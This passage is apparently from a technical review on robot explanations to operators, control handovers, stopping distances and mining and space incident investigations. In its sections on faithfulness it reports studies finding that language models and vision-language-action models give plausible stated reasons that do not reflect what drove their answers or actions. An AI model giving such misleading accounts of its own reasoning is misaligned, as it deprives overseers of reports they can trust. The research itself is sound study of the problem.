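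| Several detailed reasons | A GPS fix before the survey to improve its data, or a move to a safe depth of 5 m | 5.31 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | A GPS fix before the survey to improve its data | 5.00 | 68% |

The group that saw several brief reasons gave significantly higher ratings for understanding than the other two groups, but the differences in trust were not statistically significant. The test for understanding appears to have counted each person's ratings of the three videos separately, which makes the result look stronger than it can be with only seven people in each group.

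The participants already knew a lot about AUVs, rating their understanding above 6 out of 7 before they started. They didn't need to read that a GPS fix improves survey data, but a newcomer might. The result is therefore a better guide to what experienced crews want than to what trainees need.

Giving only one reason made the system seem inconsistent when the most likely reason changed between the operator's two questions in the second video. People who had seen all the possible reasons could expect the change. Even so, ratings for understanding how AUVs work rose over the three videos in the group that saw one reason, and ended higher than in the other groups. The ranking might therefore be different after weeks of use.

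The participants only rated their own understanding of the vehicle. The experiment didn't test whether they had understood it correctly, and people can feel sure of a misleading explanation.

### History without a cause made people overconfident

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, checked people's answers as well as their confidence. They recruited 238 members of the public online and showed them videos of a simulated inspection robot at a gas station. In five of the seven videos, the robot failed to complete its mission. The participants chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence. They then read the robot's explanation and answered both questions again.

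Each participant saw one of five styles of explanation. The table describes them for a robot with a low battery.

| Style | What participants read | Choosing the right fault | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only, for comparison | The robot was meant to go from A to B | Little change | Little change |
| Action | It could not follow its planned path | No improvement | Little change |
| Action and circumstances | It could not reach its destination because it had been working hard and was low on power | Improved | Rose |
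| Action and history | It set off, slowed to a stop and could not continue | No improvement | Rose |
| Action, history and circumstances | It set off, then slowed to a stop because it had been working hard and was low on power | Improved | Rose |

People identified the fault better only when the explanation gave the circumstances, which is unsurprising, since "low on power" more or less names the fault. The row for action and history is more worrying, because a detailed account of what the robot had done made people more confident but no better at choosing the right fault. Their accuracy fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount.

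A control room could easily produce explanations of this kind by accident, because software can turn the sequence of events in the robot's log into a fluent account of the mission. Finding the cause of those events is harder. An operator who reads that an AUV left its survey line, slowed down and turned south may feel well informed without knowing whether a current, a fault or a new objective was responsible.

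The full explanation, with both history and circumstances, also produced the most trust, significantly more than stating the goal or the action alone. But the researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and knew the real fault in every video, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a robot gave the wrong cause just as convincingly.

Robb and colleagues suggest that expert operators might find the full explanation too long. The 2018 result also suggests this, but experts still need to know the cause. "Low battery" is brief and gives the cause, while a long description of the robot's movements may leave it out.

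### Comparing the robot's choice with another

A person who asks why a robot turned right often has an alternative in mind, such as slowing down. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to explain the decisions of software that keeps ships from colliding. The software proposes a manoeuvre, and a supervisor either accepts it or takes control of the ship.

The planner considers many possible routes and gives each one a total cost:

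φ(τ) = f₁(τ) + f₂(τ) + … + f₇(τ)

Here τ is a route, and each f is the route's penalty for one consideration, such as the risk of collision, a breach of the traffic rules at sea, or a departure from the planned course. The planner chooses the route with the lowest total penalty. To explain the choice, the system compares each penalty with that of an alternative route and reports the consideration on which the chosen route does better by the largest margin.

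Suppose the planner gives turning right a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 5 for leaving the planned course, a total of 7. Continuing straight ahead gets a penalty of 10 for collision risk and none for the course, so the planner chooses the turn. The turn's biggest advantage is its collision-risk penalty, which is 8 lower. These numbers would mean little to a ship's officer, so the system instead reports how close the ships would pass.

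This explanation comes from the numbers the planner used to make the decision. It leaves out the smaller considerations, which keeps it short but may hide something that matters to the officer. It also can't include anything missing from the planner's calculations.

Four experienced officers tried the system with four recorded encounters. They generally found the comparisons useful for understanding the planner, but were less sure they had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. They also thought the explanations could slow their reactions. One officer ignored the explanation in the simplest encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could save time when several ships were involved.

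In one encounter with two approaching ships, three of the four officers rejected the planner's proposal. They wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that breaks one of the traffic rules. The planner couldn't do that, and no explanation of its costs could have resolved the disagreement. An explanation can still be useful if it leads an experienced person to reject the software's choice.

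All four officers saw explanations throughout, so nobody knows what they would have decided without them. Jose and colleagues also warn that people may like a new display because it is new. They suggest showing explanations only when the supervisor asks. This would spare supervisors from reading reasons they don't need, but a supervisor who sees nothing odd won't ask and may miss a bad decision.

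Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. This makes sense because the best comparison depends on what the person expected the ship to do. Choosing takes time, though, and the planner may have to act before the supervisor has finished exploring the alternatives.

### What nuclear and marine staff want to know

Experiments on how to word explanations assume that someone has already chosen the right information to explain. In *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*, Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 stakeholders in the nuclear sector to find out what that information is. They presented scenarios, asked what the stakeholders would want to know, and compared the answers with how people explain things to each other. Luckcuck and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the interview study, outline the method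 but don't give the stakeholders' answers.

Scenarios are a good way to ask people what they need a robot to explain. Someone who imagines a rover stopped beside a leaking drum has to decide whether it should report the radiation level, the route or the battery first. Asking only whether a robot should explain itself is less useful, because almost anyone will say yes. Luckcuck and colleagues argue for interviewing every group that depends on the explanations, including regulators and operators. They also want shorter explanations in an emergency, because reading takes time that the operator could spend preventing harm.

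In 2019, researchers published a study of twelve marine research scientists and engineers who had used a prototype conversational agent for remote robots. The study led to nine design recommendations on what such an agent should tell people and how it should word its answers.

*A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* reports other trials, in which researchers connected a chat interface to commercial control software and used it to follow an AUV survey from a control centre on shore. The trials show that an operator can question a system about a vehicle during a mission, but not that the system can correctly explain an unexpected turn.

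Different people need different explanations of the same plan. *How can LLMs learn to 'read the room'?* (Vazquez, 2026) describes a building site where robots and people work together. An AI specialist wants the probability that the mission will succeed, the site manager wants costs and deadlines, and a worker wants to know what to do next. Vazquez and colleagues developed COMPASS, a prototype that writes instructions for a language model based on the reader's role and estimated level of attention.

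A tired operator might prefer a simpler explanation, but the software then selects what to leave out. Vazquez warns that an overly simple summary could hide a critical risk. Two people could also get different explanations of the same decision and not notice that they disagree about it. A control room that uses such a system should tell everyone the same thing about the cause and any danger, and adapt only the rest.

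### When the stated reason is not the real one

An explanation can be easy to follow and still give the wrong cause. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects what produced the decision, and "plausible" if people find it convincing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness when language models explain their own answers. It cites research in which people often found these explanations persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong. A faithful explanation of a bad decision may help the operator find the mistake.

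An experiment with simulated search-and-rescue agents shows how a language model can give a likely reason for an agent's action instead of the real one. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote the agents' rules, so they knew the reason for every move. One kind of agent cleared rubble as soon as it found any, while another explored every room before clearing anything. In some situations, the agent's current move fitted both strategies.

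The researchers asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to explain these ambiguous moves. For the agents that explored first, it identified the strategy in none of 20 cases, even when it had a record of the agent's earlier behaviour. It assumed that a rescue agent would clear rubble. Language models have improved a great deal since then and would probably infer more from such a record, but no model can distinguish two strategies if both fit all the information it has.

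Zhang and colleagues then fitted a decision tree to the agent's behaviour and gave GPT-4 the branch of the tree that led to the current move. It now identified the strategy in 18 of the 20 cases. The branch showed that the agent was checking for unexplored rooms and ignoring rubble. GPT-4 still identified the agent's exact goal in only seven cases.

To test whether the explanations helped people, the researchers asked 29 participants to predict an agent's next move, read an explanation and predict again. Explanations based on the tree raised the odds of a correct prediction roughly fourfold compared with no explanation, and did about as well as explanations by a human expert. The language model's wording made a difference, since a plain printout of the tree's rules helped much less.

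The participants, who were university students, couldn't reliably tell when an explanation contained invented facts. In interviews, some said they had accepted an explanation that didn't match the agent's strategy because it might be true of some other agent. Experienced operators might be harder to fool, but a control room shouldn't depend on them to catch such errors.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations made after the event are not guaranteed to give the real cause, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People predict what a pet will do without knowing how its brain works, and an operator might do the same with a robot.

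An explanation that gives the wrong cause can still help an operator predict a robot's ordinary behaviour, but the operator needs the real cause when something has gone wrong. Suppose an AUV turns away from the shore and the explanation given is that it is avoiding shallow water, when the real cause is sonar noise that happens to be worse near the shore. The operator will predict the vehicle correctly on most days, then be surprised when the same noise makes it turn in deep water. A technician who relies on the explanation will also leave the sonar unrepaired.

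*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a language model's explanation of its own answer helps other models predict what it will do. The explanations help on average, although the result varies a lot between sets of questions. About 7% of the explanations from the leading models tested, and about 15% of those from two small models, were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong.

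In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and causing the deaths of four women by acting. It chose to do nothing and explained that it was following a principle against taking active measures. This explanation misled all the predictors, although the principle sounds like a general rule.

These models were explaining answers to written questions, so the rates may be different for robots. If the 7% rate did hold, an operator who asked for 50 explanations during a mission would get three or four seriously misleading ones and couldn't identify them from the wording. That might be acceptable for questions about routine behaviour, but it is too many for deciding whether to cancel a mission, unless the operator can check the explanation against other evidence.

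### Using a language model only for the wording

One way to reduce the risk is to let other software find the cause and have the language model explain it. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a tool from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that diagnoses faults in nuclear plants this way. A rule-based program, PRO-AID, works out the fault from sensor data and models of the plant. A language model then explains the result in plain words and answers the operators' questions.

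In a test at a facility for reactor components, the tool found a faulty sensor and explained the problem. Finding one fault is weak evidence that the tool can be trusted in complex systems, though the engineers took the test to show this. The tool also isn't a robot, and a plant has detailed models and a steady supply of data, which an AUV crew may lack.

Robotics researchers are trying similar combinations. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes systems that give a language model the robot's logs or its behaviour tree, which sets out its tasks and when to switch between them. Its own approach uses an ontology, a formal description of the things a robot deals with and how they are related. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a Heriot-Watt University thesis on robots such as pipeline inspection vehicles,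 found that both surrogates and language models could approximate a robot's decision-making satisfactorily.

Giving the language model the right facts makes it less likely to invent things, but it can still connect those facts wrongly. A log might show that an AUV's acoustic link failed at 10:02 and that the vehicle changed course at 10:03. The model could easily write that the vehicle turned because the link failed, although it may have turned for another reason. Software can help by marking which causal explanations come from the decision-making program and which the language model has inferred.

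The NATO Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation in Italy runs trials with such vehicles. Drawing on that experience, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri argue in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026) that the hardest part of a sea trial is often understanding what has gone wrong. They would use language models to help with this, but would give them no control over the vehicle.

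In one example, an underwater vehicle has three minor faults: the software for an instrument restarts, the acoustic link gets worse, and the sonar that measures speed over the seabed keeps losing contact with the bottom. Each is manageable alone, but together they can make the vehicle's estimate of its position unreliable. The operator has to find out which fault came first, which ones followed from it, and what to check before the next launch. A language model could put the events in order and suggest and rank possible causes.

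Celi and colleagues also suggest running a language model on the vehicle to choose the most useful information to send over a slow link. This could help an operator get an explanation during a mission instead of after it. But people on the surface won't see what the model leaves out, so the vehicle should keep the full log for them to check later.

Celi and colleagues are cautious about language models, which can invent facts, contradict themselves and misjudge the order of events. These weaknesses matter more when data arrives late from several computers. If one computer's clock is two minutes fast, a model may present an effect as the cause. They report no experiment but propose measuring how quickly operators diagnose a fault, how hard operators have to work and how good their decisions are. These would be better tests than asking operators whether they liked the explanations.

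### When a learned controller writes its own reasons

Vision-language-action models are learned controllers that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Some also generate written reasoning before each action, which an operator could read without a separate Explainer. But this reasoning may sound sensible and still not reflect how the model chose the movement, a problem that also affects the written reasoning of general AI agents.

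*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a direct test in which a tester overwrites the model's written reasoning and checks whether its action changes. For example, the tester replaces "keep to the lane" with "turn right" in a driving model's text. The vehicle should now turn right if the text guides its actions, so if it stays in its lane, the written reason was not controlling it.

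The paper distinguishes two standards of faithfulness. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if the written steps cause the action, which only an intervention such as overwriting can show. Behavioural faithfulness is a weaker standard that people can assess by comparing the text with what the robot does. Training directly for mechanistic faithfulness is generally impractical, so the paper develops a training method for behavioural faithfulness. A model trained this way should write reasons that match its actions more often, but a match doesn't prove that the reasons caused the actions.

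An operator offered such a controller should ask the supplier how often its actions changed when testers overwrote its written reasoning, and whether they tested this near the limits of the operating envelope. A model's actions may depend on its written reasoning on an open seabed but not in a strong current beside a platform.

Operators can test other kinds of explanation in a similar way if they have a recording of the mission and a good simulator. If the explanation is that an AUV turned because of an obstacle, they can remove the obstacle from the simulation and run the same stretch again. If the simulated vehicle still turns, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The test has to use the vehicle's real control software, because a test on a surrogate model would only show that the explanation fits the surrogate. It also takes time, so it is better suited to preparing for a mission or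 investigating one afterwards than to deciding during one whether to take control.

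## Taking control and giving it back

An operator who doubts what a robot is doing often has no time to investigate and may have to take over first. A control handover is the transfer of control from robot to person, or back. It has five steps: the robot or the operator detects that a handover is needed, the operator works out the situation, control passes, the robot confirms who is in control, and control later returns to the software.

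### What goes wrong at each step

A handover starts late if nobody sees the need for it. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes field tests of search-and-rescue robot teams. One operator got no alert when a robot's motor failed, and found out only on returning to that robot and seeing that it hadn't moved.

A warning also has to come early enough for the operator to react. In *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*, the Bristol interview study, a bomb-disposal operator wanted the display to turn yellow two or three seconds before a fault. Wireless links in bomb disposal can add a two-second delay, so a three-second warning might leave the operator one second.

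Working out the situation takes attention away from everything else. In the search trials, one person looked after three or four robots, and an operator said that whoever takes the joystick can't do anything else. If two robots had needed driving at the same time, the person in charge would have had to choose between them.

Transferring control between operator and robot can cause an accident. If a nuclear operator lets the arm drop when force feedback comes back on, they have less than a second to catch it before it hits something. On a cave run before the search trials, operators who didn't trust the software took control and rolled the robots over, damaging them.

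The robot has to confirm who is in control because the operator may be wrong about it. NSW Resources' *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant Guideline* uses an ISO definition of autonomous mode, in which the machine performs all its safety-critical functions without the operator, though the operator may still give it a destination. An operator who has just redirected a truck may therefore feel in control, although only the truck's software will brake for an obstacle.

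The mode can also change without anyone choosing it, for example when a connection drops and comes back. An operator looking at another screen could easily miss this. The display should show who is in control, when that last changed and why. A machine that can safely stay still should do so until the operator acknowledges the change.

People near the machine also need to know what it will do next. PACE Today reports that an autonomous truck and a water cart collided. The cart's driver had a display for following the trucks' paths but didn't know what this truck was about to do.

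Giving control back can fail without any alarm. In one search mission, a robot got through a narrow gap and then stayed there because its software hadn't generated another task. The operator thought a person would have had to drive it past a chair and a little further before the software generated one. After handing back control, an operator should therefore keep watching until the robot resumes work.

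Operators can also lose their manual skill when software does most of the driving, yet they still need it in conditions the software can't handle. The Bristol researchers cite an experiment in simulated remote surgery where practice with a 0.6-second delay improved performance for at least a week. That doesn't show the benefit would last for an operator who hasn't taken control in six months. Regular driving is the obvious remedy, and the bulldozer operators who drive the first push of every job get it as part of their work.

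### How quickly operators have to react

The 13 operators in the Bristol study worked with delays of up to two seconds when they controlled a robot directly. The events they described needed a reaction within zero to three seconds.

| Field | Delay under direct control | Event that needs a quick reaction | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear maintenance | None noticeable | Arm falls when force feedback comes back on | Under 1 s |
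| Surgery | None noticeable | Bleeding | Seconds |
| Underwater work | Usually little or none by cable, up to 2 s with a fault or from shore | Emergency stop during an automatic procedure | 2–3 s |
| Bomb disposal | None by fibre-optic cable, up to 2 s by wireless | Grip slips on a car door as it opens | Under 1 s |

A slipping grip is the hardest of these to handle remotely. With a delay of one or two seconds, the operator may not see the slip until the robot has already lost its hold on the door. Experienced operators can judge beforehand whether the grip is good. One team avoided the problem by fixing a crowbar to the robot with tape and cable ties, so it could hook the door and pull. Operators generally preferred preventing such events to relying on fast reactions.

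The delay people accept depends largely on the consequences of a mistake. Underwater operators were fairly relaxed when collecting rocks, because the arm would most likely damage only its own vehicle. They were more careful when connecting expensive components. The nuclear operators and surgeons all insisted on near real-time control, and some would refuse to use a delayed system.

These limits can change with experience. In the first transatlantic surgery, between New York and Strasbourg, the delay averaged 0.155 seconds, and surgeons put the safe limit at 0.33 seconds. A later trial between two Canadian cities succeeded with a delay of 0.37 seconds.

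The Bristol researchers conclude that direct control should be acceptable if the round trip is no longer than the time available for the necessary action. This limit is too generous because the operator also needs time to react. A signal to the Moon and back takes about 2.6 seconds. If the robot must respond to an event within three seconds, the operator has about 0.4 seconds to see the problem and move a hand.

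Operators can make up for some delay by slowing down. The nuclear operators, who had little experience of delay, expected to make a small movement, wait for the video to show it, and move again. One underwater crew piloted its vehicle directly but took instructions from experts on shore, who saw the video 7 to 15 seconds late. The vehicle kept going past what the experts wanted to see until the crew slowed it down. The team also tried a delay of 24 hours, and then the difficulty was how the crew interpreted the instructions.

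Nuclear operators avoided sudden handovers by letting the arm move automatically only through free space and taking full control before it touched anything. One operator gave the example of screwing in a nut, where the operator has to feel whether it has gone in crooked. Because control changes at a known point, before contact, the operator can check the camera view and get ready first. Operators of underground loaders also take over at a known point, when the bucket needs filling.

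### How far a robot travels before it stops

An operator can estimate whether a stop command will arrive in time by calculating the distance the robot covers first:

d = v × (t₁ + r + t₂) + b

Here v is the robot's speed, t₁ the delay before the operator sees the event, r the operator's reaction time, t₂ the delay before the command reaches the robot, and b the braking distance. With a round-trip delay of two seconds and a reaction time of one second, an arm moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 0.1 × 3, or 0.3 metres, before it starts to brake. If the operator sees a pipe 10 centimetres ahead of the arm, the arm will hit it two seconds before the command to stop arrives. At 3 centimetres per second, the arm would stop just short of the pipe, provided it can stop almost at once.

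A haul truck also needs a long distance to brake. ISO (1996) defines a machine's mean deceleration, a, in terms of its speed and stopping distance, which gives:

b = v² / 2a

Suppose a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour (11.1 metres per second) on level ground slows at 2 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is about 31 metres. For the table, suppose also that the round trip for a remote operator takes half a second and that the truck's own software takes 0.3 seconds to detect an obstacle.

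| Who brakes | Time before braking starts | Distance before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck's software | 0.3 s | 3 m | 34 m |
| An operator who is watching and reacts in 1 s | 1.5 s | 17 m | 48 m |
| An operator who takes 10 s to notice and react | 10.5 s | 117 m | 148 m |

If a water cart pulls out 40 metres ahead, only the software can stop the truck in time. A controller with 25 trucks will usually be in the bottom row or worse. The truck travels another 11 metres for every second the network is down.

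The calculation is still optimistic. *Improving underground mobile mechanised mining productivity with safety in mind* (2026) uses a framework, based on an ISO standard, that separately counts the time to detect the danger and alert the operator, the brake delay, and a safety margin.

Slopes make braking less certain. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* concerns a truck whose driver lost control on a ramp. Drivers at that mine were supposed to approach the top of the ramp at 16 kilometres an hour and descend at 20. Above 25, the electronic braking can't slow a loaded truck on a 10% slope, and the driver has to make an emergency stop with the service brakes. Ignoring friction, an unbraked truck on that slope would speed up from 20 to 25 kilometres an hour in about a second and a half, which is as long as the attentive remote operator in the table needs to get a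 command to the brakes.

On a steeper slope, the truck might not stop at all. NSW Resources' *Braking standards for trucks* warns that a heavy truck whose emergency brakes only just met the standards could roll away on a slope of about 13.5%. Even an instant reaction by the operator wouldn't help there, so the mine has to address the danger when it designs the road and chooses the truck.

### When the robot has to reach a safe state by itself

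A person can be the safeguard only if the time between the first visible sign of danger and the harm is longer than the delays, reaction time and braking time combined. If it isn't, the robot needs to detect the danger and enter a safe state by itself. For an arm this may mean holding still, and for a truck on level ground it means braking. The operator can still have a stop button, but the safety calculation shouldn't depend on it.

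The Bristol operators, who mostly controlled every movement, also wanted safety systems that automatically put the robot in a safe state when it goes beyond its capabilities. They gave these systems medium priority. The priority should be higher among people whose robots choose their own movements.

A truck that detects something it can't identify can request instructions from the controller while it keeps driving, or stop first and then request them. If it keeps driving, its safety depends on how fast the controller responds. If it stops first, a slow response delays production but doesn't cause a collision. Some vehicles need to keep moving to stay safe, so their designers have to provide another safe state, such as surfacing or following a route already known to be clear.

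### Sixteen missions with and without an operator's help

Robots that can stop safely still get stuck, and an operator might help them do more. Robinson and colleagues studied this in 16 missions based on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American competition in which robots search tunnels and caves for objects such as ropes, drills and dummies representing survivors.

After the first four missions, which were hour-long cave runs, the researchers found that the operators had driven the robots directly for less than nine minutes in total. This suggested that the robots might manage alone, so the researchers ran 12 half-hour missions to test this.

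The 12 missions formed six pairs, each on the same course with 16 hidden objects. In the first mission of each pair, an operator could redirect or drive the robots. In the second, the same operator could only check the objects the robots reported. Tracked robots and Spots worked together, and safety pilots walked behind them, ready to stop them in an emergency.

| Missions | Objects found with an operator's help | Objects found by robots searching alone |
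|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which probably includes two objects that came in just after time ran out in mission 8. With either figure, most of the difference comes from missions 5 and 6, where an added obstacle had narrowed a passage. The operator had got the robots through it, but robots searching alone couldn't reach the area beyond. Luck also played a part, because robots on the same course in mission 8 found 14 objects without help. Without missions 5 and 6, the totals are 76 and 72.

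The teams with an operator also covered about 11% more ground and found their first object sooner, after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds for the robots alone. The teams with an operator had two safety-related stops and the robots alone had three, too few to show that either arrangement was safer.

Helping the robots slowed the operators' other work. When operators could intervene, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a reported object, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they couldn't. They then took 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. The order of the missions may explain part of this difference, because the operators had already seen the same objects in the same places before the robots searched alone. Even so, a delay of a minute or two could matter if the object were an injured person. Robinson and colleagues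 suggest giving operators fewer robots, or leaving them free to review what the robots find.

The operators rarely used the joystick. They drove for about two minutes per mission and spent far more time setting priorities, for example by marking an area to search first. They took over to save time, to get through narrow gaps or to send a robot somewhere promising. One mentioned "panic" as time ran out, and another blamed a bad mood for some of their urge to step in.

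Both operators had done about 100 earlier runs, but they still couldn't always tell what the robots were trying to do. One operator expected certain routes to leave the robots too little time to cover the course, but they covered it quickly. At other times, the robots got stuck outdoors because their software treated the open space as a huge area still to explore. Robinson and colleagues think operators may have intervened unnecessarily because the robots communicated so little about their plans and errors.

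Watching the robots work alone made the two operators trust them more, and both said they would intervene less in future. One recommended that newcomers watch the robots this way as part of their training. Trainees who have seen the robots free themselves from narrow gaps may be slower to take control, but they should also see the robots fail, or they may learn to wait when a robot needs help.

The study had only two operators, both experts, so its results can't be used to predict how a new crew would do. The safety pilots also made the work easier, and one operator described leaving worries about dangerous situations to them. No safety pilot can walk behind a robot in a sealed nuclear cell or under Arctic ice, so an operator there would have to watch for danger as well as search, or leave both to the software.

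### Deciding when to go back to the old method on Mars

An organisation can also take control back from software over days instead of seconds. Perseverance's team agreed in advance when it would switch from the onboard planner back to fixed sequences, and Hazelrig and colleagues list the criteria.

Some criteria concerned the people on Earth. A ten-hour planning shift was acceptable on the first day if the delays looked like start-up problems. After that, 8 to 8.5 hours counted as long for a one-day plan, and 9 hours or more counted as long for a plan covering several days. If several one-day plans in a row took that long, the team would find out whether the cause was a single process or many small problems. It would decide by Thursday whether to use the planner for Friday's three-day plan.

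The team also had a way to measure how much trouble temporary workarounds caused. For each job on the shift, it multiplied the complexity of every workaround by its duration and added up the results:

burden = c₁ × t₁ + c₂ × t₂ + …

Here c is a workaround's complexity and t its duration. Adding up the burdens of all the jobs gave the total for the whole shift. Calculating each job separately is useful because one person may be overloaded while the shift as a whole is coping. The criteria set no maximum burden, so the team had to judge what level was too high.

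The criteria for the rover's safety were stricter. The team would consider going back if a simulator fault left a gap in command checking, and would probably go back if the heating system "so much as looks at us weirdly".

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes an exercise in August 2023 in which staff practised switching to the planner and back. The first trial on Mars lasted about half an hour, used dummy activities, and included deactivating a plan. In a full rehearsal on a test rover on Earth, control passed from one day's plan to the next, but heating that had to continue during the handover worked only partly.

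The planner's first version could move activities earlier or later but had to keep them in order, and the team later let it reorder them. For about six months, each shift also had a specialist who understood the planner, until other engineers took over that work.

The team wanted to be able to return to the old method but didn't want to keep both in regular use. Waldram explains that staff would have needed training in both and procedures for switching between them, which would have been confusing and made command errors more likely. Before the changeover, the developers therefore checked that the planner could handle every normal kind of work.

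According to Chien, no problem had forced the team to go back by 25 September 2025. Planning shifts were well below the agreed limits. By March 2025, the team had filed 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission. Engineers caught far more of these problems on Earth than on the rover.

Six reports involved activities that failed, and Waldram attributes more than half of those failures to flaws in the heating data. Under a literal reading of the heating criterion, the team might have had to return to fixed sequences. The criterion may have been meant mainly for the first days, or the team may have become more tolerant once it understood the faults and saw how much energy the planner saved. A team that writes such criteria should say how long they apply and who can relax them, so that it doesn't gradually get used to a warning sign it once took seriously.

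Staff still have to write fixed sequences, the old method, for some software updates and when the rover enters safe mode, a protective state in which it waits for instructions after a serious fault. They use the planner almost every day, so they need to keep practising the old method.

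## Investigating a failure and deciding whether to resume

After a failure, an investigator has to find out what the robot sensed, which actions its software selected, and what the operator saw and believed. The operator's beliefs are the easiest of these to leave out because no machine records them.

*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, then the mining regulator in Western Australia, shows how much staff's beliefs about a stopped machine can matter. In December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed at an open-pit mine in the state, and two autonomous haul trucks stopped. Staff thought the trucks had lost contact and couldn't restart by themselves, so they sent two workers to drive them away.

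The trucks were still connected. They had stopped because nearby vehicles had lost contact, and the system was projecting a "safety bubble" that held the trucks back. Meanwhile, staff were deactivating those vehicles in the system. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns and drove forward just as the workers were about to board. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way.

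| Question | Answer in this case | Where an investigator could look |
|---|---|---|
| What did the trucks sense? | A safety bubble in their way | Truck and network logs |
| What did the software choose? | To wait in "exception" mode, then resume the last command | Log of commands and mode changes |
| What did the workers see? | Two stationary trucks, but not the lights showing their mode | Interviews, camera footage |
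| What did the workers believe? | That the trucks couldn't move by themselves | Interviews, radio recordings |

Better understanding would probably have prevented this near miss. A worker who knew that a truck in exception mode can drive off at any moment would have had reason to check the lights. But DMIRS also found that staff could override a critical safety control, and that the trucks couldn't detect a person about to climb aboard.

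### Records that make an investigation possible

Investigators need a log that records the order of events and the reason for each decision. MBARI (2025), a marine research institute in California, keeps AUV logs that time each entry to the thousandth of a second. In one of them, the software registers that the drop weight, which an AUV releases to float up in an emergency, is missing. Less than nine seconds later, it aborts the mission. The entry for the abort gives the reason as an "environmental failure", whereas the times alone might suggest that the missing weight caused the abort.

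Wrong timestamps can even cause the failure. In May 2021, the Mars helicopter Ingenuity lost one camera image about 54 seconds into its sixth flight, and every later image had the wrong timestamp. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains that the navigation software predicts where ground features should appear at the time stamped on an image, and treats any difference as an error in its own estimate of position or speed. It therefore kept correcting errors that didn't exist, and the helicopter tilted back and forth by more than 20 degrees before landing safely. Engineers could work this out because the helicopter had sent back data on its motion, control inputs and power use.

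A recording of the operator's screen can mislead an investigator who doesn't also check which machine the operator had selected. In 2019, a trainee in New South Wales was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers when an excavator moved into the lane of one of them. A small side panel on the trainee's screen showed that dozer's camera views, but the trainee had just switched to another dozer to find a fault. The first dozer reversed into the excavator, then hit it several more times as it continued toward its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, and the excavator's driver was unhurt. From the screen alone, an investigator might conclude that the trainee saw the danger and ignored it, but the record of which dozer was selected shows that the trainee didn't react because they were working on another one.

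Replays can also uncover events that nobody reported. The mine where a light vehicle drove through an intersection in front of a turning truck learned of it only from a replay.

### Fifty-three truck incidents in Western Australia

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues looked for patterns in the regulator's summaries of 53 incidents with autonomous haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In the largest group of 18 incidents, a person drove another vehicle into the path assigned to an autonomous truck, and the truck braked. Seven of these ended in a collision. A truck lost traction in ten incidents, including two collisions between autonomous trucks.

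The white paper gives no counts for the other types of failure. The table shows the main types with examples, including a drill rig from a separate set of summaries.

| Failure type | Example |
|---|---|
| Lost situation awareness | A water cart's driver misread a truck's position on the map display and stopped three metres from it |
| System unaware of its environment | A truck slid on an overwatered ramp |
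| Communication failure | A truck reversed into a parked one after its connection returned |
| Unnoticed mode change | A driver calibrating a truck switched it to manual by accident, and it mounted an earth bank 15 seconds later |
| Over-trust | A driver relied on a turning truck to stop |
| Input error | Someone entered the wrong boundary, and a drill rig crossed into an area where people were working |
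| Sensor limits | A drill rig hit a parked light vehicle despite its obstacle detection |
| Complex interaction | A worker drove a recovered truck into another's path before its system had begun broadcasting its position |

The full list has 16 types, including cyber attacks, software flaws and the loss of manual skills.

An investigator who finds that a driver "lost situation awareness" still has to explain why. Some of these drivers were using the screen meant to keep them aware of the trucks. One was zooming out to find a truck's path as both vehicles entered an intersection. Another was looking away from the road at a screen mounted between the front seats. Moving the screen would probably help more than retraining such drivers.

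The incident summaries are only a few sentences long and leave out a lot. The one for the truck that reversed into a parked truck omits the lost connection, which a newspaper reported. Summaries of drill-rig collisions don't explain why the obstacle detection failed. In another summary, the regulator noted that a truck that slid off its path "operated as designed". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues respond that emergency braking may be the wrong response to a slide.

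A summary can also be wrong. The summary of the incident in which two trucks drove off during boarding states that the trucks had lost communication, as staff had wrongly believed. DMIRS published the correction 17 months after the incident.

No one can calculate an accident rate from the 53 summaries either, because they don't include the hours driven. Other figures suggest that autonomous trucks are safer overall. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the company introduced autonomous trucks.

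### A turn that existed only in the control system

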